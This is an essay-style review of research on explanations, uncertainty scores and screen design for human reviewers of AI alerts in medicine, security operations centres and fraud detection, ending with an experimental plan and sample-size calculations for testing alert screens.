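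*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) uses a clinical version of the placebo test. Clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, then saw the AI's dose, and then saw its explanation. In ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the explanation so that each feature was shown with another feature's contribution. To compare real and shuffled explanations, they combined dose accuracy and clinicians' confidence into a single benefit score. An explanation that made clinicians more confident without improving their doses could do well on that score, so studies need to report the two measures separately.

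### Explaining why a model is uncertain

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that calculates an uncertainty score for each case and divides the score among the features. This gives reasons for doubting a prediction, whereas all the explanations above give reasons for the prediction itself.

The score rests on how familiar the case is to the model. A neural network first compresses the case into a small set of numbers and makes its prediction from them. A second network, the decoder, then tries to rebuild the original features from the same numbers. It has learned from the same training cases, so it should rebuild familiar cases well and unusual ones badly. If *x<sub>j</sub>* is the true value of feature *j* and *x̂<sub>j</sub>* is the rebuilt value, the uncertainty is

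$$\sigma(x) = \sum_j \omega_j\,\lvert x_j - \hat x_j\rvert.$$

The weight *ω<sub>j</sub>* is the feature's share of the prediction, which the researchers calculate with expected gradients, a method related to SHAP. A feature therefore adds much to the uncertainty score only if the decoder reconstructs it badly and the prediction depends on it. Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution to the score.

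In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man who drank and smoked but was otherwise healthy. The prediction had an uncertainty of 0.916, and smoking accounted for 0.48 of that. An oncologist who saw this said that "smoker" was too crude a feature, and that a doctor would need to know how much the man smoked.

A SHAP chart might also have had a long bar for smoking, but it would have shown smoking as a reason to expect cancer, whereas the breakdown of uncertainty showed it as a reason to ask another question. The oncologist still had to decide what to ask, since the method can't identify which missing fact would settle the case.

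Five medical experts tried the method on nine images of blood cells. For each image, they saw the model's prediction and its uncertainty score, and said how far they agreed. They then saw which parts of the image the uncertainty came from, and said whether this raised, lowered or did not change their confidence in the prediction.

Six of the nine predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with the wrong ones in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that an uncertainty score alone does not prevent overreliance. For half of those responses, however, the uncertainty score was low, which made the wrong prediction look reliable. Nobody judged the images without the score, so the experiment can't show whether the score increased or reduced agreement with wrong predictions.

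The explanations tended to move experts' confidence in the right direction when the model was right and certain, and when it was wrong and uncertain. But none of the nine images had a correct prediction with high uncertainty, so an explanation that simply made people take uncertainty more seriously would always have looked helpful. If some of the uncertain predictions had been correct, the same explanation might have led experts to reject them.

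When the model's prediction was wrong but certain, the effect was mixed. Four responses reported more confidence in the wrong prediction, and in all four the expert said that the explanation matched their own reasons for uncertainty. These experts had correctly recognised what made the image difficult, then took the matching explanation as a reason to trust the prediction. A reviewer of the gift-card order could do the same by assuming that, because the explanation flags the new device as hard to interpret, the model must have allowed for it.

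The study had five participants and no separate control group, so it is best treated as a trial run. The experts saw the explanation immediately after the score and had to say whether it had influenced them, which may have prompted some to report an effect. They also reported changes in confidence, not new diagnoses. A larger study could randomly assign doctors to see either the score alone or the score with its explanation, then compare their diagnoses.

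### What security analysts ask for

Security operations centres watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found they receive an average of 3,832 alerts a day and ignore 62% of them. Most studies of explanations in these centres collect analysts' opinions without measuring their decisions.

Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, interviewed ten people from one security operations centre about two alerts for a network scan, a technique attackers use to look for a way in. The first alert came from a hand-written rule that fires when one address sends more than 50 packets in a second. The second came from a neural network, and participants saw it with no explanation, with an explanation from SHAP, and with one from LIME.

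An analyst can check the first alert by counting the packets, because the rule that triggered it is also its explanation. The SHAP table for the second alert listed three technical properties of the traffic, including a "time to live" value of 254. One participant said that SHAP and LIME showed features they would never have thought of checking, which would speed up their work. That would be useful if the features distinguish attacks from ordinary traffic. If the value of 254 were only a quirk of the recorded attacks in the training data, it would mislead the analyst, and an interview can't determine whether it is.

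As a group, the participants thought neither kind of alert was faster to analyze than the other, but that the neural network's alerts required more knowledge. Many wanted to understand how the model worked in general, which surprised the researchers, who had planned to hide such details. Participants also wanted to know how precise the rule or model had been in the past, what colleagues had concluded about similar alerts, and where the sensor was in the network. Like the fraud analysts, they mostly asked for information that a SHAP chart doesn't include.

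Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 analysts and interviewed 24. The interviewees rarely mentioned using detailed feature charts or uncertainty figures when they first sorted alerts. They preferred a short summary, a recognisable sign of attack such as a known malicious domain, and a suggested next step. They also wanted more than a bare percentage. One manager asked for "some context about how that percentage was generated", such as the logs or past incidents behind it.

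The participants were also willing to accept the output of a less accurate model if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. That can be sensible if the evidence lets the analyst catch the model's mistakes, but a survey of preferences can't show whether it does or whether the explanation only makes those mistakes more convincing, which is dangerous.

### Explanations written by language models

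Unlike a SHAP chart, a language model can add general knowledge that the analyst may not have, such as what an obscure command does. But it can also be wrong about the command, and its fluent account of why an alert looks suspicious may not match how the classifier computed the score.

Analysts who had a language model available used it mainly to understand evidence and rarely asked it for a verdict on an alert. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% of the queries concerned commands, typically asking what one did, 22% asked for help with writing, and another 11% concerned code and search patterns.

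CSIRO, the Australian research agency whose scientists led the project, describes this in *AI cybersecurity study* as a preference for evidence and context to support analysts' own decisions. The set-up may have contributed, because GPT-4 had no access to the company's security systems or the internet, and analysts weren't allowed to give it confidential data. It could explain a command that someone pasted in, but it had little information for judging the whole incident. Analysts using today's agents, which can search the logs themselves, might well ask for verdicts more often.

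The researchers studied the questions and not the quality of the answers, so the logs don't show whether GPT-4 improved anyone's decisions. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a system by Kaneko and colleagues that gives a language model technical details and context about a network event. Analysts rated its explanations as more accurate and actionable than a baseline model's, but these ratings also don't show whether the explanations improved decisions.

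### Measuring security decisions

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, did measure decisions, and the results favour explanations. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students sorted simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. Each saw four alerts on each of four screens, in an order that varied between participants:

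| Screen | Accuracy | Time per alert | Changed their first judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 12% |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 19% |
| Confidence display with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 s | 23% |

The counterfactual screen showed participants what would have changed the AI's recommendation. For example, the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address were not on a list of known threats. Some of these screens had sliders for trying out other values. A language model wrote the short reasons from a fixed template.

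Accuracy was 17 points higher when a written reason was added to the confidence display, a much larger gain than any explanation achieved in the fraud experiments. This may be because the explanations contained facts about the alert. If an analyst learns from an explanation that an address is on a threat list, and couldn't otherwise have known this, the explanation also provides new evidence. A fair test would show the same facts on every screen and vary only whether the AI's reasoning appeared beside them.

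The statistics are also a reason for caution. Each screen had four alerts, so a participant's accuracy could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and such coarse scores vary a lot by chance. If the answers had varied independently, the four averages in the table would give an *F* statistic (which compares the differences between screens with the remaining variation) of about 3 and a p-value near 0.04. Rajhans reports *F* = 18.42 and p < 0.001. For *F* to be that large, participants' scores would have had to follow almost the same pattern from one screen to the next.

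Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, says the study's guidelines are preliminary because the sample was small. The results combine analysts with students, and they don't show how often the AI was wrong or whether participants caught its mistakes. Every screen showed the alert with the AI, so participants might have exceeded even the 82% on their own.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes software that helped people choose which facts to look at. The software learned from simulated analysts which groups of facts, such as packet counts or traffic contents, had been useful for similar alerts. It suggested the most relevant groups and used SHAP to show the evidence for and against each type of attack, but did not recommend an answer.

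Thirteen people with no experience in a security operations centre were 21.1% more accurate (p = 0.008) and took 24% less time (p = 0.01) with a version of the software that made its suggestions once, at the start, than without the software. A version that exchanged suggestions with the user in several rounds had mixed results.

The benefit may have come from the choice of facts rather than from SHAP, since participants received both together. The datasets had 47 and 83 features, and a beginner who doesn't know where to start could gain a lot from being shown only a few of them. An experienced analyst who already checks the right ones first would gain less.

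## What should an alert screen show, and how can it be tested?

The table describes one possible screen for the gift-card order with a score of 0.70. The screen has no SHAP chart because the fraud experiments found no gain in accuracy from showing one alongside the score. Some of the items that replace the chart also have little evidence to support them, so the shop should test the screen before relying on it.

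| Item on the screen | What supports it |
|---|---|
| "Of 100 past alerts with this score, 70 were fraud" | Argument for the calibration, small experiments for the wording |
| "Of 100 alerts sent for review, 62 are fraud" | Argument |
| On some alerts, a request for the reviewer's own verdict before the score appears | Argument; experiments found less anchoring but no gain in accuracy |
| Similar past alerts with their outcomes | Simulations and ratings from four analysts |
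| Highlighting of the records that matter most | Analysts' requests and one small experiment |
| A button to escalate the order | Analysts' normal practice and an experiment on AI advice |

### The score and the base rate

The shop should calibrate the score on the alerts that reach its reviewers. This recommendation rests on the reasoning that a miscalibrated score gives reviewers the wrong starting odds. Checking calibration on all orders isn't enough, because reviewers don't see a random sample of them. At the merchant Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, special rules also sent analysts some payments from outside the review band, and these made up 6.2% of the payments in the data. A payment that scores low but triggers a rule is probably more likely to be fraud than other payments with the same score, so the score needs a separate correction for these payments. To estimate a fraud rate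 of about 15% to within three percentage points, the team needs about 540 alerts with known outcomes (1.96² × 0.15 × 0.85 / 0.03²).

The evidence for wording the score as a frequency is experimental but limited. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked 50 people with no training in skin cancer to judge 15 images of skin lesions, then showed them an AI's answer and let them change theirs. Each person saw one of four displays: no confidence score, the raw score as a percentage, the calibrated score as a percentage, or the calibrated score as a frequency. When people disagreed with the AI, only those who saw the frequency switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was higher (p < 0.001). None of the displays significantly reduced how often people adopted wrong advice.

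The frequency display was odd, however. For a score of 72%, people read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar images benign and that 51 of those 72 would be benign. Cao and colleagues got the 51 by multiplying 72% by itself. If "similar" means images with the same score, the AI would call all 100 benign and be right about 72. Squaring also exaggerates the differences between scores. When the score falls from 90% to 72%, the second number falls from 81 to 51. People may have responded to this wider spread and not to the frequency format. A simpler sentence, such as "Of 100 past alerts with this score, 70 were fraud", is closer to the wording Zhang and colleagues used, which people did follow. But neither experiment compared such a sentence with a percentage.

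Evidence from professionals is even scarcer. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found only two studies on telling clinicians how certain an AI was. In one, the information improved their diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the certainty shown was high.

Showing the base rate might help reviewers avoid a well-known mistake. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) notes that when a disease is rare, doctors often greatly overestimate the chance that someone who tests positive has it. The paper's experiment, in which 46 lay people diagnosed colds, flu and dengue, compared two AIs, one of them trained on too many dengue cases. It didn't compare screens with and without a base rate, so it can't show whether displaying one helps.

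Reminding reviewers of the base rate may not be enough. Cao and colleagues told participants during training that 20% of cases were cancer, but in their first answers participants labelled 59% of the images as cancer. The participants may have known the rate and preferred a false alarm to a missed cancer.

A calibrated score already takes the base rate into account. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.70 and then lowers it because fraud is rare counts the base rate twice. It's better to show the base rate as a comparison. In the shop's review band, 62% of alerts are fraud, so an alert with a score of 0.70 is only a little more likely than usual to be fraud.

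### Asking for the reviewer's verdict first

Someone who sees the score first may let it influence how they judge everything else, an effect called anchoring. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested a remedy, which was to have people record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eight of them recorded a provisional diagnosis first, and the other eleven saw the AI's scores and flags from the start.

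When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% in the other group (p = 0.07). The clearest sign of anchoring came from findings close to the AI's threshold of 60%:

| AI's score | Reported, AI shown first | Reported, own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| 55% to 59% (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
| 60% to 65% (flag) | 48% | 40% |

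Scores just above and just below the threshold are nearly the same, so the red flag itself probably caused much of the jump in the first group. A fraud team could avoid some anchoring by showing the score without a label such as "high risk" that appears only above a cut-off.

Giving a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output did not make the radiologists more accurate. Those who did so were 90% accurate, compared with 91% for those who saw the AI first, and both groups took about 190 seconds per image. On the findings with the most reliable answers, seeing the AI first raised accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when the AI was wrong. Radiologists who gave a diagnosis first changed only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's flags. If reviewers change their verdicts as rarely when a good classifier disagrees, they will lose most of its benefit.

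In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether 70 physicians did better by consulting a language model before or after giving their own answers, and found no clear advantage either way. Doctors who consulted it first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82% (confidence interval for the difference: −1.7 to 7.6 points). For the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who consulted it first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). The transcripts also suggested that when doctors pasted in their own answers, the model's supposedly independent analysis shifted towards those answers. A fraud classifier avoids this problem because it calculates the score before anyone reviews the order.

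Asking reviewers for a first verdict on a random tenth of alerts is easier to justify than asking on every alert, which these results don't support. The shop could then learn from past disagreements when to side with the reviewer and when to side with the classifier.

Reviewers also need an easy way to say that they can't decide. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice made people about 16 percentage points less likely to suspend judgment. Their accuracy fell by about 18 points and their confidence rose sharply. A fraud reviewer says "I don't know" by escalating an alert, and the analysts in the merchant's experiment escalated less often once they saw the score. A shop that changes its screen should watch for a similar drop in escalations.

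### Similar past alerts

A SHAP chart doesn't show how earlier orders with similar bars turned out. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* describes a way to add this information. The software finds the past cases with known outcomes whose SHAP values are most similar to the alert's. It then plots them as dots around the alert, placing more similar cases closer and colouring each dot by the case's true class. If most of the nearest dots are false alerts, the reviewer has a reason to doubt the current alert.

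The distance between two cases is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their SHAP values. Suppose the gift-card order has values of 0.35 for the e-mail address and 0.15 for the device, and an earlier order has 0.32 and 0.19. The differences are 0.03 and 0.04, so the distance is 0.05.

Comparing the feature values directly would be simpler, but it can match orders that the classifier treats quite differently. The researchers give the example of a decision tree that first splits on whether a payment exceeds $10,000. Payments of $9,990 and $10,010 would go down separate branches even if they were otherwise identical.

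Grouping alerts by similar SHAP values can also distinguish alerts that share a score. Suppose half the shop's alerts at 0.70 are scored mainly on a new device, and 50% of those are fraud. The other half are scored mainly on the e-mail address, and 90% of those are fraud. The score is calibrated for the whole group, since 70% are fraud, but it is 20 points too high for the first half and 20 points too low for the second. A reviewer would need past outcomes for each half, not just a SHAP chart, to see this.

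To estimate what a reviewer would conclude from the plot, the researchers weighted each past case by one divided by its distance:

$$c = \frac{\sum_j y_j/d_j}{\sum_j 1/d_j},$$

where *d<sub>j</sub>* is the distance to past case *j*, and *y<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if that case was positive and 0 if it was negative. Here is an example with four past cases:

| Distance | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | true alert |
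| 2 | 0.50 | false alert |
| 2 | 0.50 | false alert |
| 4 | 0.25 | true alert |

The true alerts have a combined weight of 1.25 out of 2.25, which gives 0.56. Without weighting, two true alerts out of four give 0.50.

The formula does not work for an identical past case, because its distance is zero. The researchers replace the zero with a small number, which gives that case a very large weight. If the shop added one identical false alert and set its distance to 0.01, the alert's weight would be 100 and the estimate would fall from 0.56 to 0.01. A human reviewer would probably not lower the estimate that much because of a single order.

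The researchers tested the method on "simulated users", which means they applied the formula to alerts without involving any people. They compared how well the resulting estimates and the model's own score ranked true alerts above false ones. Three of the four datasets were public, and the fourth contained real fraud data from a large Dutch bank.

The estimates mostly ranked alerts better than the score on the bank's data, on a dataset about customers leaving a company, and on one about speech sounds. On the census data they did worse on average, and beat the score only when the number of past cases was within a narrow range. SHAP distances usually worked best, and ignoring distance was the worst option on all four datasets. On the bank and speech data, the method typically needed at least 20 past cases to beat the score. Even 20 cases give only a rough estimate. If the true rate of fraud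 among such orders is 70%, the rate among 20 of them can be 20 points higher or lower by chance.

These simulations test whether the plot contains useful information, but they don't test whether a busy person would extract it. The simulated user also ignored the score and the order itself, both of which a real reviewer would see.

Four fraud analysts at the bank then tried the method while thinking aloud. Their screen showed the score, a SHAP chart and the plot. On average, they rated it 5.64 out of 7 for usefulness and 5.96 on a second scale, which evidently measured ease of use. The researchers concluded from the analysts' comments that the plot visualized their existing intuitions about which fraud rules to trust. The researchers therefore expect it to help most with alerts about which an analyst doesn't yet have a strong intuition. The sessions didn't measure whether the analysts' decisions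 improved, and analysts have given good ratings to explanations that didn't help them.

Showing people similar cases has had disappointing results elsewhere. The medical imaging survey *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) describes a study by Nicolson and colleagues in which ten clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with both the prediction and explanations based on typical examples. The explanations made the clinicians more confident but did not significantly change how much they relied on the model, and some clinicians did worse. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out that pathologists already compare doubtful samples with familiar ones, so examples may suit the way they work. But a poor measure of similarity will retrieve unhelpful examples.

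A shop that tries the method has to choose its past cases carefully. The researchers included the classifier's training data, but a flexible model can partly memorise those cases and give the frauds among them higher scores than equally suspicious new orders. A new false alert with a high score could then appear among old frauds on the plot, so it would be safer to use only cases the classifier didn't train on. The shop also has to keep the real proportions of frauds and honest orders, because undersampling would distort the plot just as it distorts scores. Refused orders often have no confirmed outcome, and the researchers suggest giving cases without one a different colour.

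### Typical examples

In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) measured the effect of changing which examples people see. They recruited 98 people online to judge whether a model had correctly identified handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Each of the 36 digits appeared with three examples of the class the model had predicted, and half the predictions were wrong.

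One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours, the examples that the model treated as most similar to the digit. These can hide a mistake, because if the model misreads a badly written 4 as a 6, the closest 6s may be badly written too, which makes the match look convincing. The other group saw examples chosen by a method that first finds which parts of the image matter for each class, then picks examples that resemble a typical member of the class in those parts. A misread 4 then appears beside three typical 6s and looks out of place.

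| | Nearest neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong predictions (1 to 5, higher = more correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right predictions | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgments | 65% | 70% |
| Time per digit | 15.7 s | 12.9 s |

People who saw typical examples were better at spotting wrong predictions and no more suspicious of correct ones. They didn't find the examples more helpful or trust the system more, so an opinion survey would not have shown the benefit.

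The experiment had no group that saw the prediction without examples, so it compares two ways of choosing examples but can't show how much either helps. Participants also compared shapes, whose differences are easy to see. Comparing an order with three typical frauds across dozens of features would take much longer. And an honest order can look exactly like a typical fraud, so typical examples would then strengthen the reviewer's wrong impression. For fraud alerts, I expect past false alerts to be at least as useful as typical frauds, but that needs its own experiment.

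### Rearranging the case file

Attributions could also help reviewers without appearing on the screen. The software would use them to decide which parts of the case file to highlight or move to the top, and the reviewer would read the facts rather than the attributions. The fraud analysts asked for something like this, with the important information in one window. Weerts and colleagues found that SHAP charts led students to discuss facts they would otherwise have ignored, which indirectly supports this approach.

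Other professionals have made similar requests. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), one analyst valued seeing the facts about possibly linked crimes side by side without a separate search for each, and participants wanted to remove features that didn't matter to the case. The child-welfare screeners in *Sibyl* (2021) were more used to the word "factor" than "feature". The designers also avoided calling contributions "positive" and "negative", and later offered a view with two side-by-side tables, one for each direction. People reviewing fraud alerts could easily take "positive" to mean good news.

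The experimental support for selecting facts comes from a test in which 13 people sorted security alerts more accurately when software by Singh and colleagues chose the facts for them. Much of the gain came from false alerts, which 7 of the 13 classified correctly with the selected facts and nobody did with all the facts. Participants reported using explanations about equally on both screens, so the selection probably made the difference. On a third screen, where they could switch between the selected facts and the full list, they did no better overall than with all the facts, and nobody classified the false alert correctly. However, that screen always came last, and each person judged only one false alert per screen.

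A fraud team can't safely hide everything the software didn't select, because the fact that clears a customer may be in a record the classifier never used. For an order to a new delivery address, a useful screen would highlight the address and open the call-centre log beside it, where the reviewer might find a note that the customer has moved. A small mark could show which facts the score already includes, so that reviewers don't count them twice. Highlighting records in place may also be better than moving them, because experienced analysts know where to look. These suggestions are based on reasoning rather than test results.

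### Four screens to compare

A test of any of these ideas needs at least four versions of the screen:

- the case data alone
- the data and the score
- the data, the score and the explanation
- the data, the score and a placebo explanation

The explanation can be a SHAP chart, a plot of past cases or a highlighted case file. The placebo explanation should be hard to recognise, because the fraud analysts readily noticed that theirs was poor. For a SHAP chart, the team could keep the order's own feature values but use the bar lengths from another alert with the same score. For a case file, the team could highlight records at random.

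Reviewers should use the screens in different orders, so that practice and fatigue affect all four equally. This plan does it with four reviewers and four sets of alerts:

| Reviewer | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Data | Score | Explanation | Placebo |
| B | Score | Placebo | Data | Explanation |
| C | Explanation | Data | Placebo | Score |
| D | Placebo | Explanation | Score | Data |

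Every set appears once with every screen, nobody judges the same alert twice, and each screen comes directly after each of the others exactly once. Larger groups can repeat the pattern. The team should assign alerts to sets at random and shuffle them within each set.

The alerts used in a test should include the same share of frauds as reviewers see in normal work, because a different share might change how often they flag a case. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and flagged 59%. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists had flagged 34% of the same mammograms. The study rate may also have been higher because no healthy woman had to come back for more tests. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* argues that comparisons between arms remain valid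 if every arm has the same extra cancers, even though the rates don't carry over to normal screening. This is plausible if the extra cancers change behaviour equally in every arm, but a team comparing alert screens would have to assume that extra frauds do the same.

The team should also agree on the penalty for each kind of error before it sees any results. Amarasinghe and colleagues chose theirs after the experiment. Setting the penalties first would make the results more convincing, provided the team also tries other values. Reviewers should be able to escalate alerts, with a penalty for the time this takes.

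The team should ask reviewers for their reasons right after a decision, but only on a random fifth of the alerts, because having to justify every decision may change how people work. It should also log which records each reviewer opens. The crime analysts sometimes took a case number from the AI's display and looked it up on another screen, so a log of the AI's display alone would have missed part of their work.

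### True and false alerts separately

An alert screen can improve reviewers' overall accuracy while making one kind of error more common. In the mammogram study, AI support raised radiologists' accuracy from 75% to 81%. They correctly cleared 69 more healthy women but missed 23 more cancers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the harm of a missed cancer compares with the harm of a false alarm.

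Results for false alerts also show which reviewers are most likely to accept the software's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. An average over all readers and scans would have hidden most of the AI's effect on inexperienced readers.

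*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports the overall error rate, false positives and false negatives for a judge who received recommendations from a risk-assessment tool. The recommendations did not significantly change any of the three.

If reviewers give a first verdict, the team can also measure appropriate reliance. Von Felten and colleagues use two measures from Schemmer and colleagues, and both are simple in alert review because the classifier has labeled every case as fraud. Among alerts that reviewers first called honest, the team counts how often they change to fraud when the alert is true and how often they stick with honest when it is false. A good explanation should raise the first number without lowering the second.

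Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest letting analysts practise with a screen, giving them a performance review and measuring only the decisions they make afterwards. The test would take longer, but it would better predict how the screen would perform after a few months.

### How many decisions the test needs

Suppose reviewers are right 82% of the time with the score, as they were at the merchant, and the team wants to detect a rise to 87%. With the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, each arm needs

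$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[0.82(0.18)+0.87(0.13)\bigr]}{(0.87-0.82)^2} \approx 820$$

decisions. Four arms make 3,280 decisions, or about 55 hours of work at a minute each. With 500 decisions per arm, as in the merchant's experiment, a team could reliably detect only a rise to about 88%. If it plans three comparisons between arms and lowers the threshold to 0.05/3 to allow for them, it needs about 1,090 decisions per arm.

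The formula assumes that all decisions are independent, but a careful reviewer will tend to be right more often than a careless one. If each reviewer uses only one screen and makes *m* decisions, the team has to multiply *n* by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two decisions by the same person. With 41 decisions per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3, so each arm needs 2,460 decisions from 60 reviewers. Asking fewer people to do more work won't solve the problem. Twenty reviewers with that correlation are worth at most 20/0.05 = 400 independent decisions, however many alerts they judge.

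Rotating the screens, as in the plan for reviewers A to D, removes much of this difficulty because it compares each reviewer with themselves. Reviewers may still differ in how much a screen helps them, and some alerts are harder for everyone, so the analysis has to allow for both. Everett and colleagues used a statistical model with separate terms for participants and cases. Fogliato and colleagues estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling participants, each with all their decisions, instead of single decisions.

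Detecting a change in the number of missed frauds takes far more alerts. If 15% of alerts are fraud, 820 decisions include 123 frauds. Each arm needs about 380 frauds, or about 2,550 alerts, to detect a fall in recall from 49% to 39%. That was roughly the difference between the score alone and the score with explanations at the merchant. Four arms of that size would take 170 hours at a minute per alert, before allowing for repeated reviewers. A team that can't spare the time could drop the data-only screen, which it doesn't need to test whether an explanation adds anything to the score.
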